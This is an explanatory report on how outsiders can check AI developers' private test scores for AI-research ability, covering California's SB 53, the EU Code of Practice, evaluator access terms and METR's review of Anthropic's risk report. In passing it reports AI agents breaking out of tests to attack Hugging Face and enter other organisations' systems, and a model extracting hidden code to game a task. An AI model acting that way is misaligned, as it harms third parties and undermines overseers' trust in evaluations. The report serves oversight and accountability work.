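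Todd preferred Anthropic's index for this question because he considers agentic coding more relevant than mathematics to whether AI can speed up AI research. Even so, he thought a fluke, catching up or a larger training run was a more likely explanation than a feedback loop. Epoch's later scores support Naam's view of the industry as a whole, where progress stayed close to the trend, more than his view of Anthropic, whose released models gained ground.

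In September 2026, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims made for language models, disputed that GPT-6 Astra was artificial general intelligence. His objection concerns the level AI has reached, not how fast it is improving. A model could fall well short of general intelligence and still speed up the engineering of its successor.

### When a mismatch should prompt questions

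Many gaps between a private claim and public scores have innocent explanations. These rules can help an outsider decide which ones to raise:

- Match the company, the models, the dates and the baseline before comparing rates of progress. If the developer hasn't stated them, ask for them first.
- Don't build a case on one model. A score that is uncertain by 3 points makes a rate measured over one year uncertain by about a fifth. An acceleration of 1.2 over one year could easily be noise, while 1.9 would be hard to explain that way.
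- Take it seriously if a new model clearly beats its predecessor on public research tests but not on the private suite, especially if the private score keeps it below a capability threshold. Ask about the tools, time and number of attempts allowed, and whether the developer excluded any tasks.
- If the private score jumps and public scores don't, check whether the public tests still had room to rise. If they did, ask whether the tasks changed, whether the developer trained the model on similar ones, and whether the score belongs to an unreleased model.
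- Compare the developer's documents with each other. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that the 81-page system card doesn't mention it.

A developer could answer many of these questions with little work by running several older public models on its private suite and publishing only their scores. Outsiders already know how those models rank on public tests. If their ranking on the private suite were very different, the developer would have to explain what the suite measures, and could start to do so without revealing any tasks.

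## What California and the European Union require developers to report

When a developer's private claim doesn't match public scores, an outsider can ask for an explanation, but the developer can ignore the question unless a law requires an answer. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act both require the largest developers to report on the risks of their models. Whether either law helps outsiders check a private test score depends on whether its reporting requirements cover the internal task suite, whether anyone verifies the score, and who is allowed to see it.

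### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

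The act covers companies that train a "frontier model", meaning one trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Ten thousand processors, each doing $10^{15}$ operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total. Most of the duties relevant here apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above \$500 million in the previous calendar year.

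A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework describes the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of third parties and its handling of risks from models used inside the company. The developer could raise its limit for internal research tasks from 50% to 60% without anyone's permission, as long as it published the new framework, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change.

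The developer must follow its own framework, so its legal obligations depend on how the framework is worded. A developer that promised to report results on 120 fixed tasks would break the law if it quietly dropped 20 of them, but one that promised "appropriate evaluations" probably wouldn't. The law therefore gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks.

SB 53 may not reach tests of AI research ability at all. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over \$1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

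- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Speeding up AI research isn't on the list. A developer can treat it as a possible cause of loss of control, which would bring its tests of AI research ability into the assessment, or it can decide that the link is too weak.

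When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report, which can be part of the system card. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and describes how far third-party evaluators were involved. SB 53 doesn't require outside testing, so a developer can lawfully report that no third-party evaluators were involved. The developer could also state in its summary that the model was below the research threshold without giving the score or the number of tasks.

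A model that only the company's own staff use doesn't require a transparency report. This is a serious gap for AI research, because a model can speed up a company's research without going on sale. A large developer instead sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

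Only officials with a specific need to know may read these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. SB 53 requires the office to review reports of safety incidents but doesn't require it to review the summaries. The law also doesn't give the office a right to see the tasks or run the model.

The main legal protection against a false number is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer cited its 41% as evidence of safety without disclosing other runs that scored 47% and 52%, the statement could well be misleading. An honest grading error probably wouldn't break the law, because the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

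Only California's Attorney General can sue for these penalties. A large developer faces at most \$1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue.

Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Most developers would probably call their internal tasks trade secrets.

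### Whistleblowers in California

Employees are most likely to know about the 47% and the 52%. SB 53 protects those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop or punish them for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. They must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and they can report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager.

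If an employee sues and shows that their report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

SB 53's whistleblower protection may not cover engineers who build research tasks, since they may have no formal responsibility for safety incidents. It also doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. However, California's general whistleblower law still applies, and it also protects other employees who report violations.

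### The European Union's Code of Practice

The AI Act's strictest safety duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means models that are as capable as the most advanced ones and could do serious harm on a large scale. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. The Code is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

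The Code covers AI research ability much more clearly than SB 53 does. Developers that sign the Code must always assess the risk of people losing control of a model, and it names AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI as a possible cause. It also lists the ability "to automate AI research and development" as a potential source of systemic risk. A developer that had tested its model on internal research tasks would struggle to argue that the results were irrelevant.

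Those results belong in the Model Report, which the developer sends to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, so a developer couldn't leave out the 47% and the 52%. It must also describe the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, and compare the scores with any existing human results.

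For each relevant evaluation, the developer includes in its report at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office can ask for more. It receives the report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions, so its staff would see some of the secret tasks.

Five samples may be too few to reveal a problem. Suppose the grader wrongly rejected 11 correct solutions in a suite of 120 tasks. The chance that five randomly chosen tasks include at least one of these errors is

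$$1-\binom{109}{5}\Big/\binom{120}{5}\approx 0.39$$

With 40 tasks, the chance would be about 99%. An official would still need enough expertise to see that a rejected solution was correct, so the right to ask for more samples is much more useful to an AI Office that has AI researchers on its staff.

The developer must also justify its conclusion that the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for problems such as under-elicitation. If a model scored 41% against a threshold of 50%, and the margin of error reached the threshold, the developer would need to defend that conclusion carefully. The Model Report also covers how the developer uses the model to build other models, and how it expects to use AI to improve the model over the next six months. The AI Office may learn more about research automation from those answers than from the score.

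The AI Office normally gets the Model Report by the day of release. A developer acting in good faith can deliver it up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first. A developer must usually update the reports for its most capable models on the market at least every six months. Models that never leave the company are also poorly covered, because the Code requires risk assessment throughout development but requires developers to send a Model Report only if they release the model on the market.

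The public gets far less information than the AI Office. Developers must publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it. The 41% figure could therefore appear only in the AI Office's copy.

### When the Code requires outside testing

Under the Code, both the developer's own staff and qualified external evaluators must test the model. The external evaluators must be free of the developer's control and have no financial, operational or management dependence on it. The developer gives them information such as test sets and past results "as appropriate", so they might see the internal test suite. However, the Code doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the developer will rerun it.

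One of two exceptions lets a developer skip external testing if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. A model with a real advance in capability shouldn't qualify. But if the developer tested it below its full strength, the low scores could help it qualify, and the external evaluators who might have noticed the problem would not test it.

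The second exception applies if the developer can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

### The Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, Article 91 of the AI Act lets it request documents and any other information it needs to check whether a developer complies. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model.

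This is a large change from May 2026, when regulators still depended on developers to volunteer access, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, and in extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

EU fines for failures such as inadequate safety measures can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A developer that might risk California's \$1 million penalty would have to take a fine of that size much more seriously.

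### What happens to the 41% under each duty

| Duty | Does it reach the internal suite? | Who checks the number? | Who may read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 framework | Only the threshold, and only if the developer treats research automation as a catastrophic risk | Nobody; the Attorney General can sue if the developer breaks its own rules | The public, apart from redactions |
| SB 53 transparency report | On the same condition, and a summary is enough | Third-party evaluators, if the developer uses any | The public, apart from redactions |
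| SB 53 internal-use summary | On the same condition | Nobody has a stated duty to | A few state officials |
| EU Model Report | Yes, if the results bear on systemic risk | The AI Office can, from the samples and methods | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| EU external testing | Evaluators may receive the tasks | Evaluators, mainly through their own tests | The AI Office, and the public if the evaluators publish |
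| EU information request | Yes, if the Commission asks | The Commission, with its own tests if necessary | The Commission |

A member of the public could use the two laws together by asking the developer whether its Model Report contains the 41%, every other run and the tasks it excluded. The developer can refuse to answer. But a misleading answer about how it manages catastrophic risk could break California law, and the AI Office would have the Model Report that contradicts it.

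### What the Commission had requested by late 2026

The Commission used its new powers within a month. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, though Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data.

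It isn't clear whether these requests were binding. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives their title as "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request. But requests about general-purpose models must warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so a developer that replies has good reason to be accurate.

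The requests followed security incidents over the summer. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission during tests. According to the headline summary of *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The dispute also matters for tests of AI research ability, because much of what an outsider would want to know about happens before a model goes on sale.

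Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that all the companies had replied by early November (DN, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). The AI Office was still analysing the answers. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed.

Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A regulator can't learn from developers' reports what the developers have missed.

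Neither round, as officials have described it, asked for scores on AI research tasks. But in November the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on recent developments, including the automation of AI research, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool, which an employee could use to report missing test runs.

Developers' filings in California are harder to follow because the internal-use summaries are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must produce annual reports from January 2027, but these will cover anonymised details of safety incidents, not the summaries.

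### Audits and the remaining gaps

In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain objected that the most demanding obligations in the European rules rely on what developers declare about themselves. They called for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and evaluation results. The AI researcher Stuart Russell joined the letter, according to Uuk. The Commission already has the legal power to do much of this, so it may now be limited more by staff and technical skill.

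When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it argued that developers should have to disclose more detail about their tests than the bill required.

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, includes a requirement that developers register with the state. California legislators proposed two other bills in 2025. Under SB 813, private bodies approved by the state would certify developers, and AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors.

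How much an audit would help in checking the 41% score depends on its scope. An auditor who checked only whether the developer had followed its own framework would not find out whether the model could have scored higher.

Federal law could also override the state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Congress could override SB 53 with its own law. Uuk reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. That may make Congress less willing to remove state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

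## Agreeing on access, confidentiality and the right to publish

Few outsiders have the AI Office's power to demand a developer's internal test suite. An evaluator who wants to read the 120 tasks, or find out about the runs that scored 47% and 52%, usually has to sign a contract with the developer first. The contract determines what the evaluator can check and how much of it they can publish.

### What the evaluator gets to see

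The developer and the evaluator have to agree on which models to test. The developer can offer a public model, one it is about to release, checkpoints (copies saved during training) or models that only its own staff use. For AI research ability, the strongest internal model matters most. A version without safety filters also helps, since a refusal can look like a lack of ability.

For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final version and one without safeguards, along with the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. This reasoning and full records of each attempt can change how a score should be interpreted. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer, which anyone who saw only the score would have counted as a success.

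Access to internal documents can range from short written answers to complete test records. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used a checklist of written assurances from OpenAI on matters it couldn't check itself. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites an assurance of this kind, in which OpenAI confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results.

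An evaluator checking the 41% could ask the developer to state in writing whether any run of this suite scored 50% or more. Answering would reveal no trade secrets, and a developer that had seen the 52% would have to admit it, refuse to answer or lie. But a written answer can't reveal an error that the developer hasn't noticed, such as a grader that rejects correct solutions.

### Three levels of access

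Charnock and colleagues sort these choices into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which are unrelated to Anthropic's AL0 to AL5 scale of automation.

| Access level | The model | The developer's own test results | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts, outputs and reasoning; checkpoints; versions without safety training | Statements about internal runs, including conflicting results | At least 20 business days |
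| 2 | Also further training on the evaluator's data, and the probability of each possible next word | Also a detailed description of the methods | At least 20 business days |
| 3 | Also the model's internal activity, which the evaluator can read and change | Also full reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

The authors consider level 1 the minimum under the EU's Code of Practice and think developers could offer level 2 today. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried level 3 access to the internals of a closed model.

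A developer doesn't have to choose the same level in every column. For the 41% score, the test records matter much more than the model's internal activity. An evaluator could learn at level 1 that another run had contradicted the score, but would need the transcripts from level 3 to regrade the answers. The evaluator could therefore reasonably ask for level 3 documents and only level 1 access to the model.

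Deeper access to the model can partly make up for a lack of time. If evaluators can see the probabilities the model assigns to each answer on a multiple-choice question, a single run might show them that it would be right 60% of the time, so they need fewer repeated runs. This helps much less with a research task that takes hours, because success depends on thousands of steps.

### How long evaluators have had

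The EU's Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and AEF-1 describes that much time as often necessary for substantially new systems. Evaluators have usually had far less, according to the published figures compiled in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. miclchen used an AI model to collect these figures and then spot-checked them, so individual entries could be wrong.

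| Model | Evaluator | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
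| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long.

Reading three attempts at each of the 120 tasks, at an hour per attempt, would take an evaluator 360 hours. Two people working eight hours a day could do 320 of those hours in 20 business days, but only 48, or 13%, in three days. They could give the rest to AI agents, as METR and Redwood Research had to when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. But those investigators warned that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

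Long testing periods take up the developer's staff time and can delay a release. The model may also change so much during testing that the evaluator has tested the wrong version. An internal task suite avoids part of this problem, because an evaluator can read the tasks and check the grader months before the new model exists.

### Security and payment

An evaluator that holds confidential research tasks could leak them or have them stolen. One that works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues list protections that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the measures under discussion in October 2026 included having employees watch evaluators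 at work and barring evaluators based at one company from working at another at the same time.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a developer that kept the prompts from an outside test could train its next model on them. OpenAI has agreed in some cases not to retain evaluators' data, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

According to the same post, OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money, free use of its models or both, and never makes this compensation depend on their results. Some assessors decline it. Even compensation that doesn't depend on results can create a conflict of interest, because an evaluator that needs next year's contract has a reason to avoid offending the client.

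Other business between the two companies can create the same problem. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate it, and the two run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that those who work inside a developer shouldn't have other significant business with it. Nonprofits can avoid the problem by using their own money, but then they need donors whose funding can keep up with the industry. Other industries have much more evidence on who should pay an auditor.

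### Veto, redaction and disclosure

Developers usually ask for publication review, which is the right to read an evaluator's report before release and to redact or block it. The wording of the agreement determines how much power this gives them.

Suppose an evaluator finds the run that scored 52%. If the developer has a veto, it can block the whole report, and readers may never learn that there was an evaluation. If the developer can only redact, the report comes out without the 52%, and readers may assume that nothing important is missing. If the evaluator also has the right to disclose that the developer removed something important, readers still don't get the number, but they know to be careful with the 41%.

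METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude gave the public the least protection. METR later wrote that no one should consider this work an audit of either model. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right to share its findings outside the companies, and it could not test the final version of GPT-4 or train the model further.

OpenAI's published contract excerpts from 2025 also require an evaluator to get written approval before publishing research. OpenAI's confidential information includes its unreleased models, their outputs and whatever the evaluator discovers by using them, so even a score that the evaluator measured itself on an unreleased model would be confidential. One excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential too, so an evaluator bound by it might need permission to tell readers about the approval requirement.

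METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions after their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

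### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

METR negotiated better terms for a single review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the process. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies saw in draft a week before publication but had no right to approve.

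The companies had other ways to keep information out. Before approving the release of its information, a company could leave the project without METR telling anyone, so readers wouldn't know if a fifth company had joined and left after an unfavourable private report. Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

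METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships had influenced its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason and objected to relatively few redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these compromises makes the report more credible. But the compromises all favour the companies, so a reader can trust the criticisms METR published more than the absence of others.

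### The argument over vetoes

Developers have good reasons to keep some information confidential. Some of these are commercial, but Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also points out that some safety-related information could help malicious actors. A developer that couldn't keep such material private would probably show evaluators much less of it. METR also considers it very reasonable for a developer to check a report for accidental leaks.

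The same fact can be both a trade secret and important evidence of risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. The overlap is almost complete for the internal task suite, because the tasks are both the secret and the evidence.

A veto also distorts what the public learns. Suppose evaluators check ten developers' scores and find that six hold up and four don't. If the developers block three of the four bad reports, the public sees seven reports, six of them favourable. About 86% of the scores would seem to hold up, when the true figure is 60%. Readers who know about the veto would have to discount every favourable report, so an honest developer that would never use its veto has a reason to give it up.

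A narrow right to redact would protect most secrets without this distortion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends terms much like those SecureBio already sets, under which a developer can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. He wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged employee-like access.

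There had been two small trials. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, but they couldn't query the model involved.

The pledges left the right to publish unsettled. Reuters' sources said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, although Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their conclusions and decide what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators, which means it could still block those reports. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

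On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research in November still had substantial redactions.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary, and some are much narrower than an employee's access:

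- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. OpenAI chooses which employees they can speak to, though Apollo can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI must approve its staff and can refuse requests for more access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access. Transluce is taking no payment beyond computing, equipment and workspace.
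- **METR** plans to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) and has provisionally agreed to test its monitoring of AI agents.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Apollo's terms on interviews would matter a great deal in a check of the 41% result. If an employee told Apollo about the 52% result, Apollo couldn't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms, which also let Apollo disclose that OpenAI had refused to confirm something. That disclosure would give readers a useful warning, but only if the evaluator had heard about the run.

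Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn for what it described as breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputed this.

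The agreements differ most in what the evaluator can tell the public:

| Arrangement | Could the developer block publication? | What could it keep out? | Could the evaluator disclose this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's early tests | Yes | All findings | METR had no right to disclose findings |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, where the text relied on non-public information | Non-public information | METR disclosed the approval requirement |
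| Frontier Risk Report | No, but a company could withdraw early | Non-public information about itself | Yes, but not a silent exit |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce controls its report, within the limits in the next column | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Yes, if the restrictions affected its conclusions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo can publish its own conclusions | Confidential evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Yes |

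Transluce's restriction on internal-only models would be a serious problem for a test of AI research ability. An evaluator could find that the model OpenAI's researchers use every day scored 60%, but be allowed to publish only the released version's 41%. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company would see the higher score even if the public didn't.

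By late November, the plans for the four organisations covered alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but not AI research ability. They will therefore be of little direct help to an outsider who doubts OpenAI's claim to have built an automated research intern. Evaluators inside the company could check that claim against the session records, but only if OpenAI agreed to add this check to their assignment.

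## Reviewing a developer's written risk assessment

An evaluator can check a good deal from outside the company, as long as the developer shares its risk report and answers questions about it. The evaluator examines the developer's written argument and decides whether the evidence supports the conclusion, without rerunning any tests. In the 41% example, this is how to examine the last claim, that the score shows the model is below the threshold.

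METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports this way. The most instructive case is its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published on 8 May 2026. Anthropic had concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish it.

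### How the review works

METR had already used most of the procedure on a report about whether Anthropic's models might sabotage people's work, in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It has five steps:

1. List the main claims in the developer's argument.
2. Grade each claim for adequacy of information (did the developer explain its evidence clearly, or leave gaps it could easily fill?), analytical rigour (does the reasoning support the claim?) and agreement (does the reviewer believe the claim, given all the evidence it has?).
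3. Put questions to the developer in writing.
4. Share drafts of the review with the developer.
5. Publish the grades along with every disagreement and its severity.

A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue casts real doubt on a claim but probably doesn't change the conclusion. A critical issue is likely to affect the conclusion.

It is useful to grade a claim separately from the information supporting it because a claim can be true but badly supported. A reviewer of the 41% result might agree that the model is below the threshold, because public benchmark results support that conclusion, but still grade the information as inadequate because the developer hasn't said how many runs it made.

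For the 2025 review, Anthropic filled in a checklist of assurances similar to the one METR had used with OpenAI for GPT-5. METR then asked follow-up questions in writing and in calls with staff, such as how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

Sharing a draft review lets the developer correct the reviewer's misunderstandings and fix its own report. An earlier draft of the 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. This improved the report, but the public couldn't see everything that Anthropic had originally got wrong.

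In May 2026, METR avoided this by publishing two versions of its review. One covers the report as Anthropic originally wrote it, and the other assumes corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends the first to readers.

The process took about two months. Anthropic gave METR non-public material on 6 March, and METR sent back a list of disagreements on 25 March and a full draft on 14 April. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it let the review appear without redactions.

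### The argument METR reviewed

Anthropic's argument started from the claim that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research. Anthropic understands AI research better than other fields, so it treated automation of AI research as an early proxy for automated research in general. The company reasoned that if Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the model was very unlikely to automate dangerous research elsewhere.

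A developer would normally support the starting claim with test results. But Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

METR picked out five claims. These are its grades in the updated review:

| Claim | Rigour | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at or very close to full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
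| This is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now | Significant issues | Not graded | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not graded | Yes |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident about the model's limits, its risk reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not graded | Yes |

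METR was uncertain about the second claim because a model could fall short of full automation and still be dangerous. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could be far faster. Anthropic did not account for this possibility in its argument.

METR also thought AI research was probably a good early proxy for other fields, but that Anthropic should have argued for this explicitly. Anthropic could have compared its models with human experts in several fields, or used randomised trials to measure how much the models helped those experts.

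Anthropic's report also relied on non-public evidence, including its internal task suites for AI research. METR had seen some of this evidence in other work with the company. But its review doesn't mention any attempt to rerun the tasks or regrade the answers, and METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out of the public report. The grade "sufficient" therefore doesn't mean that METR verified any private score.

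### The survey of 16 staff

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

All 16 people would have chosen that answer whether they privately put the chance at 2% or 45%. Anthropic wanted to show that a risk was very low, but this question couldn't distinguish a very low chance from one close to even. METR graded this as a significant issue and suggested adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people give any percentage.

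Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card that five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The risk report then stated that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined".

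That was wrong. One of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. In fact, fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one didn't answer. METR treated the error as a significant issue in its original review. It dropped the issue from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

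Anthropic also followed up only with the people whose answers implied a higher risk, so if any of the other eleven had misunderstood the question, nobody would have found out. Checking only the failed tasks in a test suite for errors has the same fault. People may also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pushed anyone hard, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

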